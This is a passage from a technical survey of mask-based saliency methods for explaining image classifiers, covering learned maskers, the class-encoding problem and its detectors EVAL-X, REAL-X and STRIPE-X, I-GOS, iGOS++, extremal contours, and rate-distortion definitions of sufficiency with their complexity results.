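1. Update the classifier on the original photographs and on copies with the marked regions removed.
2. Save a copy of the classifier from time to time, in a pool of up to 30.
3. Draw a classifier, choosing the newest one half the time, and update the masker so that this classifier becomes less certain once the marked region is gone.

If the masker hides only the dog's face, the classifier can learn to recognise dogs by their legs, and the masker then has to hide the legs too.

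The masker trained against many classifiers had a localisation error of 36.1%, compared with 53.5% for the same masker trained against one fixed classifier. Over ten training runs, the lower error stayed between 36.0% and 36.3%. Żołna and colleagues attributed the fixed-classifier result to artefacts and tested this on 37 classifiers. Most of them failed when the regions marked by that masker were removed, but their accuracy rose dramatically when a simple inpainting algorithm filled the holes. The masks had evidently left much of the object visible, so a masker's shared weights are not enough to prevent artefacts. Inpainting did not help with the masks learned from many classifiers.

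Using many classifiers probably helps less than the gap between 53.5% and 36.1% suggests, because the fixed version had neither a smoothness penalty nor a preservation term. Dabkowski and Gal's masker had both and reached 36.7% with a fixed classifier.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, compared the two kinds of training more systematically. They point out that a masker trained against a fixed classifier shows what that classifier relies on, while a classifier-agnostic masker shows everything that some classifier could use. The classifier-agnostic masker may therefore be unsuitable for explaining any particular classifier. In the example with doubled pictures, it would mark both copies even if the classifier being explained ignored the one on the right.

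Phang and colleagues' masker is a two-layer network that reads the classifier's internal features and receives no class label. They changed one part of the training at a time and measured the localisation error on 50,000 photographs set aside from the ImageNet training set:

| Training | Fixed classifier | Changing classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Best single objective | 39.7% | 34.0% |
| Keep the class when the region is shown, raise entropy when it is hidden | 35.7% | 33.4% |
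| The same, reading only the last two of five feature levels | 36.1% | 33.2% |
| The same, with removed pixels filled by DeepFill | 39.4% | 33.6% |

Combining the two objectives helped most with the fixed classifier. The generated fills made localisation worse, although they had improved several methods that search for each mask separately. Phang and colleagues suggest that classifiers updated during training need realistic fills less because they learn to handle masked images.

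The best recipe was chosen for its low localisation error, so it is a recipe for outlining objects. On the same photographs, a fixed crop of the central half of the picture scored −0.09 on the saliency metric, better than the 0.04 and 0.11 of the two maskers in the third row, even though the crop does not depend on what the picture contains.

A masker may need little training data. With ten photographs from each of the 1,000 classes, the classifier-agnostic masker had a localisation error of 38.5% on the official validation images, compared with 35.8% after full training. Most of this difference came from the shorter training time. When Phang and colleagues trained on all the photographs for the same short time, the error was only 0.7 points lower than with ten per class. The number of classes mattered more than the total number of photographs, since ten photographs from each of 1,000 classes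 worked better than 125 from each of 100. A classifier's later features apparently already contain most of the information about where the objects are.

### Masks for all classes in one pass

Dabkowski and Gal's masker has to run once for each class of interest. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) kept the classifier frozen and trained a masker that outputs a separate mask for every class in a single pass, for example 20 masks for a PASCAL VOC photograph. The masker uses DeepLabV3, a network designed to outline objects, but starts from random weights so that no earlier training on object outlines can influence the masks.

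During training, the program merges the masks of all classes present in the photograph into one mask $m$ by taking the highest value at each pixel. It merges the masks of the absent classes into a second mask $n$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(x \odot m) - \lambda_e H_C(x \odot (1-m)) + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_{\text{area}} + \lambda_{tv}\big[TV(m) + TV(n)\big]$$

The first term is low when the classifier predicts only the right classes from the kept region. $H_C$ is the entropy of its output for the rest of the image, divided by the number of classes, and the loss is lower when this entropy is high. The area term penalises the average values of $m$ and $n$. It also compares sorted mask values with a target, as extremal perturbations do, but sets a minimum and a maximum area for each class in the image instead of one exact area.

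Stalder and colleagues tested whether the masks were specific to their classes by applying the "dog" and "cat" masks separately to photographs of dogs and classifying the results with VGG16. Without a mask, the average probability of "dog" was 58.0%.

| Method | Probability of "dog" through the dog mask | Through the cat mask |
|---|---|---|
| Stalder and colleagues | 57.6% | 5.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 41.9% | 8.2% |
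| RISE | 45.1% | 23.7% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's loss | 61.2% | 57.6% |

With 20 classes, a classifier with no information would give each a probability of 5%, so the new cat masks removed almost all the evidence of dogs. The last row tests Stalder and colleagues' own network trained with the 2017 masker's loss, because they could not retrain the original masker on photographs with several classes. If they left out the training with wrong classes, the poor separation is unsurprising, because Dabkowski and Gal had the same problem without it.

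The masks also agreed fairly well with human outlines. On PASCAL VOC with VGG16, pixel accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 70.5% for Grad-CAM. On COCO with ResNet50 it was 65.3%, below the 70.4% that an empty mask would score. Stalder and colleagues report that this combination was the hardest to train, and that masks for photographs of people sometimes included a spurious area near the top.

Some of the masks clearly reflect the classifier. In one photograph without a bottle, VGG16 gave "bottle" a probability of over 60%, and the masker marked a region for that class. Masks for trains often included the tracks. But the training used the correct labels even for images the classifier would have misclassified. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that the masker may sometimes detect an object better than the classifier does, and in those cases its mask cannot explain the classifier's output.

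### How a mask's shape can give away the class

Maskers have a more serious problem when they are trained together with the predictor, the network that evaluates their masks. The predictor classifies the masked image, and training rewards the pair for correct classifications and small masks.

In encoding, the masker classifies the image itself and passes the answer to the predictor through the position of the pixels it leaves visible. For example, a masker could show only the top-left pixel of every cat photograph and only the bottom-right pixel of every dog photograph. The predictor would learn that a visible top-left pixel means "cat", and would reach 100% accuracy even if both pixels always showed a blank wall.

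*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan et al., 2021) showed that a masker can encode the class in its choice of pixels in L2X, a published method that trains a masker and a predictor together and limits the number of visible pixels. With only one pixel visible per handwritten digit from MNIST, the predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time.

They also proved that such behaviour can be optimal. If the image fully determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution for joint training with a size penalty leaves at most one pixel visible. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are 785 such masks, more than enough to encode ten digits. Allowing two visible pixels adds 306,936 masks, enough to encode the masker's confidence as well as its predicted digit.

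### EVAL-X and REAL-X

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues developed EVAL-X. They train a new predictor on images with random masks, in which each pixel has an even chance of being visible. The masks do not depend on the image, so their shapes carry no information about the class, and the predictor has to use the visible pixels. Ideally, it learns the probability of each class given those pixels. They then give it the masker's selections as test inputs.

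REAL-X uses the same idea for training. The predictor learns only from random masks, while the masker learns to choose pixels from which this predictor can identify the class. The two networks can therefore no longer agree on an arbitrary code. The results on MNIST were:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE, another jointly trained method | 93.1% | 50.3% |
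| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

For ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing, so L2X's single pixels contained almost no evidence.

L2X's accuracy also fell on chest X-rays, where the task was to distinguish enlarged hearts from normal ones, from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X. Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. These rankings are good evidence that REAL-X selects medically useful regions, though a classifier could also rely on regions that no radiologist would use.

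### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave the problem a precise definition. Let $v$ be a set of pixels, $a$ their values, and $E_v$ a variable that is 1 when the masker selects exactly that set. A masker does not encode if, for practically all its selections,

$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) = P(y \mid x_v = a)$$

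This condition means that once we know the visible values, learning that the masker chose these pixels tells us nothing more about the class $y$. The cat-and-dog masker violates it. If half the photographs show cats, seeing a white top-left pixel leaves the probability of "cat" at 0.5, but knowing that the masker selected this pixel raises it to 1.

Encoding can also occur when the visible pixels are relevant. Puli and colleagues use an example with three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ 90% of the time, and if $c = 0$, it equals $b$ 90% of the time. A masker could show $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0', but never show $c$. If we know only that $a = 1$, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. If we also know that the masker showed $a$ rather than $b$, we can infer that $c = 1$, even though $c$ is hidden, and the probability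 rises to 0.9.

Jethani and colleagues give a medical example. For patients with chest pain, the level of troponin, a marker of heart damage, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A masker that shows only the relevant image hides the troponin level that made it relevant.

EVAL-X does not reliably catch this kind of encoding. Puli and colleagues proved that a masker with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but an encoding masker can still score higher than an honest one that falls short of the best score. They therefore proposed STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for the extra information in the choice of pixels:

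$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a)\big]$$

$I$ is mutual information, which is zero when the choice adds nothing. For the three bits, with EVAL-X measured as the average log-probability of the correct label and $\alpha = 20$, the value they used in their experiments, the scores work out as follows:

| What the masker shows | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
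| Always $c$ | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Always $a$ | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| $a$ or $b$, depending on the hidden $c$ | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| $c$ and whichever of $a$ and $b$ matters | −0.33 | −0.33 |

EVAL-X ranks the encoding masker second, and STRIPE-X ranks it last. Puli and colleagues proved that with a large enough $\alpha$, every encoding masker scores below every non-encoding masker. In practice, other networks estimate both parts of the score, and their errors can change the ranking.

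ROAR, a test that removes the selected pixels and retrains a classifier on the rest, fails completely in this example. Once the relevant bit is removed, the other two carry no information about the label, so the encoding masker gets a perfect score.

REAL-X also produced encoded explanations. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, in which a colour determined whether the upper or the lower animal photograph set the label. When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it showed the relevant animal and hid the colour in every image. Training on random masks had prevented arbitrary codes, but the masker could still base its choice on pixels it did not show. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) found a similar weakness in EVAL-X, the test used to detect encoding. On film reviews, deliberately encoded explanations of ten words or word fragments reached an EVAL-X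 accuracy of 83.7%, high enough to escape detection.

### What a frozen classifier prevents

Dabkowski and Gal, Stalder and colleagues, and Phang and colleagues, in the fixed version of their method, all use a classifier whose weights do not change, so it cannot learn a new code. If the classifier has been trained only on whole photographs, nothing in its training would lead it to classify a lone top-left pixel as a cat, so the cat-and-dog masker would fail.

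But the classifier may already respond to some shapes by accident, such as an oval patch that resembles a balloon. The masker has many chances to find such shapes during training, and the artefacts in Żołna and colleagues' fixed version suggest this happens in practice. Jethani and colleagues object more generally that masked images are unlike anything a frozen classifier was trained on. Random replacement content reduces this problem but does not remove it.

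Freezing the classifier also does not prevent a masker from using hidden pixels to choose which pixels to show. In the three-bit example, a frozen classifier that handled missing bits correctly would still do better if the masker showed $a$ or $b$ depending on $c$ than if it always showed the same single bit. A tight size limit makes this more likely, because showing the pixels that determined the choice would use some of the allowed area.

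The classifier-agnostic maskers fall between these cases because their classifiers keep learning from masked images. The risk is fairly low in the method of Żołna and colleagues, which rewards the masker for making the classifier uncertain and so penalizes holes whose shape reveals the class. Phang and colleagues add an objective that rewards the masker when the classifier succeeds on the kept region. This could in principle lead the masker to encode the class in the mask and the classifier to learn that code. Their maskers passed ROAR, but that test can miss such encoding.

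EVAL-X and REAL-X use a new predictor, which avoids unfamiliar inputs but changes what the masks explain. If the predictor is trained on correct labels, the masks show which pixels are informative in the data, whether or not the original classifier uses them. To explain a particular model, Puli and colleagues recommend training the predictor on that model's outputs instead. The masks then explain the right model, but a second network still has to estimate the classifier's output when part of the image is missing.

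### Speed against unfamiliar images

Stalder and colleagues timed several methods on 210 PASCAL VOC photographs with VGG16. Their masker took 8 seconds for all 210, Grad-CAM 11 seconds, RISE about an hour and a quarter, and extremal perturbations almost six hours. Training the masker took up to 12 hours. With 12 hours of training included, the masker is faster than extremal perturbations only for more than about 420 photographs, or for fewer if a small training set is enough.

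It is less clear how well a masker handles new kinds of images. Żołna and colleagues left some ImageNet classes out of training. With 950 classes in the training set, the localisation error on the 50 missing classes was 36.7%, compared with 35.6% when training included them. With only 200 classes, the error was 41.3% on those classes and between 45.0% and 48.1% on the groups left out. The masker had therefore learned something general about objects. But all the test images were ImageNet photographs, so the results are weak evidence of how it would handle X-rays or drawings. They also measure whether the masker finds objects rather than whether it describes a classifier.

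A masker trained on many images can support broader claims about a classifier than a mask optimized for a single image. For instance, it could quickly produce masks for many held-out photographs of chocolate sauce, which would help test whether the classifier relies on spoons in general or only in Fong and Vedaldi's example.

The same averaging makes a masker less reliable when the classifier behaves unusually. Faint adversarial noise can change a classifier's answer, but a masker trained on ordinary photographs could not have learned which parts of the noise matter. Dabkowski and Gal's masker and Stalder and colleagues' masker receive no information about the classifier's current response, so they could keep marking the dog after the classifier's answer has changed to "toaster". Phang and colleagues' masker does receive the classifier's features, which the noise also changes.

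A user can check any mask by running the classifier twice, once with only the marked region visible and once with that region hidden. If the scores are inconsistent with the mask, a slower search on that photograph may find a better one.

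## Better search directions and simpler mask shapes

The search for a single photograph's mask can stall at a local minimum or produce an artefact. Researchers have tried to prevent this by using better search directions and allowing fewer mask shapes.

### I-GOS: a gradient averaged along a path

Blurring the whole image lowers the class score, so no search is needed if that is the only goal. Qi and colleagues use this fact in their method I-GOS (Integrated-Gradients Optimized Saliency). It steers each step towards the fully blurred image and uses the 2017 method's penalties for size and roughness to keep the region small and smooth.

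At each step, I-GOS computes the gradient at $S$ points, usually 20, on the straight line from the current mask $m$ to the all-zero mask, and averages the results:

$$d(m) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\nabla_{m}\Big[f_c\big(\Phi(x;\, t_s m)\big)\Big], \qquad t_s = \frac{s}{S}$$

The term with $s = S$ is the ordinary gradient. The other terms come from increasingly blurred versions of the image. The two penalties keep their ordinary gradients.

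The earlier example of a confident dog classifier shows why this can help. The raw score for "dog" was 8 above the score for "cat", and the dog's head contributed 10 to the difference. Suppose one mask value $m$ fades the head, making the difference $10m - 2$. At $m = 1$, the derivative of the probability is only 0.003, which gives the search very little guidance. The averaged derivative is 0.21, because the path includes images where the classifier changes its answer. I-GOS starts from the untouched photograph, without the blurred disc used in the 2017 method.

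Each direction requires 20 gradients, so I-GOS first tests a long step along it and shortens the step until the original objective falls by enough. On average, a run takes 13 steps and about 6 seconds, less than half as long as the 2017 search on the same graphics card. I-GOS also adds different random noise to the image at each point on the path, to make artefacts less likely.

The averaged gradient is not the gradient of the original objective, and Qi and colleagues cannot prove that the search converges. They never saw it diverge, but it sometimes stopped at a local minimum. Khorram, Lawson and Li (2020) point out in *iGOS++* that the averaged gradient is the exact gradient of a different objective, which averages the class score over all $S$ masks on the path.

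Qi and colleagues tested both searches on 5,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Network and mask resolution | Deletion, 2017 search | Deletion, I-GOS | Insertion, 2017 search | Insertion, I-GOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, 224 × 224 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 0.416 | 0.525 |
| VGG19, 28 × 28 | 0.106 | 0.090 | 0.534 | 0.570 |
| ResNet50, 224 × 224 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.496 | 0.585 |
| ResNet50, 28 × 28 | 0.115 | 0.106 | 0.556 | 0.599 |
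| ResNet50, 7 × 7 | 0.226 | 0.161 | 0.600 | 0.663 |

I-GOS was better in every row, but its lead over Grad-CAM was much smaller. With ResNet50, Grad-CAM's 7 × 7 maps scored 0.168 on deletion and 0.652 on insertion, and took less than a second to compute.

Some of the improvement comes from the added noise rather than the new direction. Without the noise, I-GOS's insertion score for VGG19 at 224 × 224 fell from 0.525 to 0.419, almost the same as the 2017 search's, and its deletion score was worse than the 2017 search's. At 28 × 28, the noise made little difference.

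The penalty weights also affect the comparison, because the table uses the best weights for each method. With the weights that suited the 2017 method, the two searches had similar insertion scores for VGG19 at 28 × 28, 0.542 for I-GOS and 0.534 for the 2017 method. Raising both weights a hundredfold improved I-GOS to 0.570 but reduced the 2017 method to 0.521. At this resolution, the new direction may help mainly because it lets the search work with stronger penalties, which produce better masks.

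### iGOS++: one region for both games

I-GOS still optimises only for the deletion game, in which a mask can succeed by breaking up evidence without covering it. In a photograph of a tiger beetle, I-GOS blurred scattered points along the thin legs. The network no longer classified the image as a beetle, but it could not identify a beetle from those points alone either, because they showed too little of the legs.

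Khorram and colleagues therefore also require the region to produce a high score when everything else is blurred. Their search adjusts a deletion mask $m_x$ and a preservation mask $m_y$, and the product $m_{xy} = m_x \odot m_y$ has to do well in both games:

$$\min_{m_x,\, m_y}\ f_c(\Phi(x;m_x)) - f_c(\Phi(x;1-m_y)) + f_c(\Phi(x;m_{xy})) - f_c(\Phi(x;1-m_{xy})) + \lambda_1\|1-m_{xy}\|_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{BTV}(m_{xy})$$

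In all three masks, 0 marks the evidence. The final mask is the product of the preservation and deletion masks, so it is 0 wherever either of them is 0. This suits images with redundant evidence, such as two dogs, where the preservation mask may keep only one dog but the deletion mask has to hide both. Khorram and colleagues report that two separate masks worked better than a single mask with both goals.

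The last term is the bilateral total variation:

$$\mathrm{BTV}(m) = \sum_u e^{-\|\nabla x(u)\|^2/\sigma^2}\,\|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta$$

The penalty on changes in the mask is weaker where the image also changes. If neighbouring pixels have the same colour, the full penalty applies. If their colours differ by $\sigma$, the penalty's weight drops to 0.37, and at $2\sigma$ it drops to 0.02. This helps the mask cover a whole leg instead of scattered dots on it. It also draws the mask's outline towards edges in the photograph whether or not the classifier uses them, so a neat fit around an object is weak evidence about the classifier.

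*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective from the same research group, reports that iGOS++ raised the insertion score from 0.66 to 0.73 at 7 × 7, and from 0.59 to 0.72 at both 28 × 28 and 224 × 224. With iGOS++, fine masks restored the class score almost as well as coarse ones. For the tiger beetle, 6% of the pixels were enough for 99.2% confidence.

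iGOS++ optimises something very close to the insertion score, so its higher scores are unsurprising and less convincing than a case from medicine. Khorram and colleagues applied the method to a network that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Some of the masks highlighted characters printed on the image, whereas Grad-CAM's coarse map highlighted only the chest area. The network still diagnosed COVID-19 when the chest was blurred and only a printed character was sharp. Removing the characters from the data significantly improved the classifier's precision and recall.

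A better search direction can still miss good masks. In the retrospective, a search over combinations of cells on a 7 × 7 grid found small sufficient regions more reliably than I-GOS did.

### Extremal Contours: a region set by 13 numbers

Karimzadeh and colleagues restrict the shape of the mask instead. Their region is star-shaped, which means that a straight line from its centre to any point in the region never leaves it. A single function $r(\theta)$, the distance from the centre to the boundary in direction $\theta$, therefore describes the whole outline:

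$$r(\theta) = r_0 + \bar s\,\tanh\Big(\mathrm{Re}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k e^{ik\theta}\Big)$$

The radius $r_0$ gives a circle, and the sum adds waves around it. The wave with $k = 2$, for example, makes two bulges on opposite sides. The factor $\bar s$ limits the height of the waves. In coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the image, the radius of a shape with $r_0 = 0.5$ can vary between 0.1 and 0.9.

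Each $w_k$ is complex, so it counts as two real numbers. With two coordinates for the centre and one number for $r_0$, the mask has $2K + 3$ free parameters. The main experiments use $K = 5$, which gives 13 parameters, compared with 784 in a standard 2017 mask.

For a pixel $p$ at distance $\rho_p$ and angle $\theta_p$ from the centre, the mask value is

$$m(p) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\tau\,[\rho_p - r(\theta_p)]\big)}$$

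The paper prints the difference in the brackets the other way round, which would make the mask 0 inside the region and contradict the paper's formula for the preserved image. The number $\tau$ sets the sharpness of the edge and rises from 1 to 100 during the search, so a pixel 0.1 inside the boundary has a mask value of 0.52 at first and almost exactly 1 at the end. Because the early mask is soft nearly everywhere, distant parts of the image can influence where the contour moves.

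The search compares embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network represents an image internally. Let $e_o$ be the embedding of the original image, $e_p$ the embedding when everything outside the region is blurred, and $e_d$ the embedding when the region itself is blurred. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\cos(e_p, e_o) + \cos(e_d, e_o) + \lambda_a\,\alpha + \lambda_r\sum_{k=1}^{K}k^2|w_k|^2$$

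where the cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and $\alpha$ is the share of the image inside the contour. The last term discourages a wavy outline. For waves of equal size, its penalty is 25 times higher at $k = 5$ than at $k = 1$.

This loss does not depend on a class, so the method can be used on networks without class labels. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the mask shows what the network needs to represent the picture, whereas an I-GOS mask shows what supports a chosen class, such as "dog".

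### An area weight that adapts

The weight on area changes during the search:

$$\lambda_a = \min\Big(5,\ \frac{1}{1-\cos(e_o, e_p)}\Big)$$

The weight is 1 when the preserved image has a similarity of 0 to the original, 2 at a similarity of 0.5, and 5 from 0.8 upwards. The search therefore favours small regions most strongly once they preserve the embedding well. The formula fits the paper's stated aim of enforcing compactness only after that point, although one sentence in the paper describes the opposite behaviour.

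Karimzadeh and colleagues write that the weight makes manual tuning unnecessary, but its limit of 5 is still a choice. Once the similarity exceeds 0.8, the search will shrink the region by 1% of the image whenever this worsens the two cosine terms by less than 0.05 in total. Fong and colleagues criticised this kind of fixed trade-off in the 2017 method.

A second version avoids the problem by penalising the difference between the mask's area and a chosen area. Karimzadeh and colleagues used it to draw contours covering 10% to 70% of an image and compared the results with those of randomly placed circles.

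For pictures with several objects, the method can optimise several contours at once and take the highest mask value at each pixel:

$$\bar m(p) = \max_{i=1,\dots,N} m_i(p)$$

The loss adds up the areas of the contours separately, so any overlap counts twice and the contours tend to spread out. They must start in different places, or they would receive identical gradients and never separate. The user also has to choose the number of contours, $N$. In one illustrated failure, four contours did not cover the main objects.

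### Masks from a network that takes area as an input

Karimzadeh and colleagues contrast their contours with the masks of Byra and Skibbe, who use a small network to compute each mask value from the pixel's position and the desired mask area. The network is an implicit neural representation because its weights store the mask in place of a grid of values. Training it for one photograph takes 4,000 steps, or about three minutes, and each step uses a random mask area between 2.5% and 20% of the image.

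The implicit mask has many free parameters. The connections between its five hidden layers alone have over 260,000 weights, about five times the number of pixels in a 224 × 224 image. Its smoothness comes from how the network's output varies with position and area, and from a filter applied to that output. The mask doesn't have to form a single region, so it can show scattered evidence that one contour cannot, but it offers less protection against stray fragments.

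On 752 ImageNet photographs with detailed object outlines, an average of 68% of the implicit mask lay on the object, compared with 63% for extremal perturbations and 58% for Grad-CAM. On 2,230 difficult PASCAL VOC photographs with only rough boxes, the figures were 44% for the implicit masks and 46% for extremal perturbations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Byra and Skibbe acknowledge that their method trains a second black box to explain the first.

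### Contours against smooth masks

Karimzadeh and colleagues tested their contours on 100 ImageNet photographs of single objects and 100 COCO photographs. They used a ResNet-50 trained on labelled images and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. Relevance mass is the share of a map's total value that falls inside the human annotation. Relevance rank takes as many of the highest-ranked pixels as the annotation contains and measures how many lie inside it. The table compares the contours with the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues:

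| Test | Smooth masks, ResNet-50 | Contours, ResNet-50 | Smooth masks, DINO | Contours, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, relevance mass | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.758 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet, relevance rank | 0.638 | 0.596 | 0.616 | 0.601 |
| COCO, relevance mass | 0.514 | 0.602 | 0.538 | 0.652 |
| COCO, relevance rank | 0.462 | 0.478 | 0.454 | 0.481 |

The contours had a higher relevance mass than the smooth masks in three of the four comparisons, and a lower one on ImageNet with ResNet-50. With 100 photographs per test, the 95% confidence interval for each relevance mass is about ±0.07, so the two ImageNet differences are small compared with the uncertainty.

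For DINO on COCO, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, a variant that averages over several reference images, both had a relevance rank of 0.492, above the contours' 0.481. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that contours consistently achieved the best relevance rank on COCO. Relevance rank does put a nearly binary mask at a disadvantage. If the annotation is larger than the contour, the remaining pixels all have values close to zero, so their order means little.

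The paper also measured faithfulness on ImageNet by perturbing parts of the image and checking whether the most highly rated parts affected the prediction most. With ResNet-50, smooth masks scored 0.091 and contours 0.050. With DINO, contours scored 0.045 and smooth masks −0.052 in the main results. The appendix is supposed to repeat these scores with confidence intervals, but it lists −0.033 for contours and 0.010 for smooth masks, and both intervals include zero. The paper's claim that contours are more faithful for DINO therefore has no reliable support.

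The search took an average of 8.6 seconds for a contour and 6.1 seconds for a smooth mask. A contour has fewer parameters to adjust, but every step still has to run the network on the edited images.

### What a rounded region cannot show

A contour is always smooth and connected, even for a network with random weights, so its neat appearance is not evidence that the classifier uses one compact part of the image.

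When the evidence is scattered, the contour has to include irrelevant pixels to cover it all. Suppose a classifier relies on two round spots of radius 0.1, with their centres 1.2 apart in an image 2 units wide. The spots cover 1.6% of the image, but the smallest star-shaped region containing both covers 3.8%, because it has to include some of the space between them. The classifier therefore uses less than half of the marked area. The search might instead mark only one spot.

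Long, thin evidence is also hard to capture. Seen from its middle, the end of a strip nine times as long as it is wide spans only about 13 degrees, while one full wave at $k = 5$ spans 72 degrees. Karimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours rounded shapes and captures elongated objects poorly, even with several contours. The legs of the tiger beetle would be hard to capture for this reason. A star-shaped region also cannot have holes, so it could not mark the rim of a cup without also covering the coffee inside.

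The relevance scores hardly penalise these faults. Annotators outline whole objects, so a rounded region on a single large object will score well even if the classifier uses only a few of the object's details. Comparing the contour with a less restricted mask of the same area would be more informative. If the less restricted mask preserved the embedding much better, and still did so with a different replacement, the evidence would probably be scattered or elongated.

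### Where the search starts

By default, a contour starts as a circle in the middle of the image, covering about 20% of its area. Karimzadeh and colleagues started the search from nine positions, and it found the same object each time with only slight differences in outline. They add that starting close to the evidence makes the search faster and less likely to stop at a local minimum, especially for irregular objects.

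This agreement shows that the search is stable, but it is partly due to the constraint, which leaves fewer ways for two runs to differ. Byra and Skibbe's more flexible masks could differ completely between runs, although their average figures don't show this because they combine five training runs per image. Stability doesn't require a simple shape, however, since Trędowicz and colleagues report masks that were stable across random starts even though each pixel had its own free value.

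Gu and colleagues study where to start a search that uses no gradients. The search divides the image into 64 superpixels and ranks them by repeatedly adding the one that raises the score most. Their method, TRACE, looks for the best set of a fixed size to use as the starting set. The program ranks the superpixels in this set, keeps the fewest top-ranked ones that together reach 80% of the set's score, and returns the rest to the pool. The ordinary search then ranks the remaining superpixels.

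In the earlier example with three segments, a greedy search starts with A, the best single segment, and scores only 6 with two segments. If it starts from the set of B and C, it scores 4 with one segment and 10 with two. The starting set therefore changes the final ranking, and a poor set would leave the wrong segments at the top. A contour, by contrast, can move away from its initial circle.

With a ResNet-101 classifier, starting from the TRACE set raised the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 and reduced the number of classifier runs per image from about 4,080 to 3,730. The insertion score improved more for CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, rising from 0.843 to 0.868 in its ViT-L/14 version. But the deletion score got worse, rising from 0.130 to 0.142 for ResNet-101 and from 0.046 to 0.072 for another version of CLIP. This is probably because TRACE chose its sets only for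 how well they preserved the score, so redundant evidence could remain elsewhere in the image.

Gu and colleagues also compared plain greedy search with iGOS++ on a language model that answers whether an object is present in a photograph. Greedy search scored 0.931 on insertion and 0.371 on deletion, while iGOS++ scored 0.775 and 0.754. They argue that gradients are unreliable in such models because the answer depends on the text as well as the image. Averaging the gradients along a path does not appear to fix this.

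## Regions sufficient to preserve an output, and why there are many

The basic preservation game doesn't specify how far the output may move or how the missing pixels may vary. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) specifies both in a formal definition of sufficiency.

### Sufficiency as a limit on distortion

Let $S$ be the set of pixels to keep. Every other pixel gets a random value from a chosen distribution, which turns the image $x$ into an edited image $y$. The expected distortion $D(S)$ measures how much this changes the output, and the rate-distortion function $R(\epsilon)$ gives the size of the smallest set that stays within a limit $\epsilon$:

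$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x)-f(y)\big)^2\Big], \qquad R(\epsilon) = \min\{|S| : D(S) \le \epsilon\}$$

The terms come from data compression. The kept pixels are a compressed description of the image, and the distortion is the resulting error in the classifier's output.

If the output is always 0 or 1, the distortion is half the probability that the output changes. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, use a small example with three black or white pixels. The classifier outputs 1 if pixels 1 and 2 are both white or if pixel 3 is black. Suppose all three are white, so the output is 1, and random pixels are black or white with equal probability:

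| Pixels kept | None | 1 | 3 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the output stays 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Distortion | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.15, either pixel 1 or pixel 2 is sufficient on its own. With a limit of 0.1, the smallest sufficient set contains both. Keeping pixel 3 is worse than keeping nothing, because a white pixel 3 is evidence against an output of 1.

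The distortion is stricter than FIDO's average over generated fills. If a score of 0.5 becomes 0 with half the fills and 1 with the other half, the average is still 0.5, but the distortion is 0.125.

Sufficiency still depends on the distribution of the random pixels. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing absent features independently and drawing them to fit the features present. The two approaches agree only if the features are independent, and neighbouring pixels are not. A region can therefore be sufficient when the remaining pixels are filled in realistically but insufficient when they are replaced with random noise.

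### Why the smallest region is hard to find

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a sufficient set of at most $k$ pixels exists is NP^PP-complete for classifiers with binary inputs and outputs. Researchers believe the complexity class NP^PP to be much harder than NP. There are too many candidate sets to try them all, and checking even one set exactly can require counting the classifier's outputs over all possible fills.

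Random sampling makes it manageable in practice to check whether a set of pixels preserves the output, but finding a small set is still hard. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, where $d$ is the number of pixels and $\alpha$ is any fixed number between 0 and 1. Keeping every pixel already gives a set within a factor of $d$, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better result.

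The proof by Macdonald and colleagues builds a logic puzzle into a classifier. The classifier outputs 1 if its first group of pixels encodes a solution to the puzzle, or if every pixel in a much larger second group is 1. In the image to be explained, every pixel is 1. The first group contains several copies of each puzzle variable, and a variable counts as 1 only if all its copies are 1. Keeping the copies therefore sets the variable to 1, while randomising them almost always sets it to 0. A small set of pixels is sufficient if the puzzle has a solution, but otherwise a sufficient set must include nearly all of the second group. An algorithm that could reliably tell these cases apart could therefore determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

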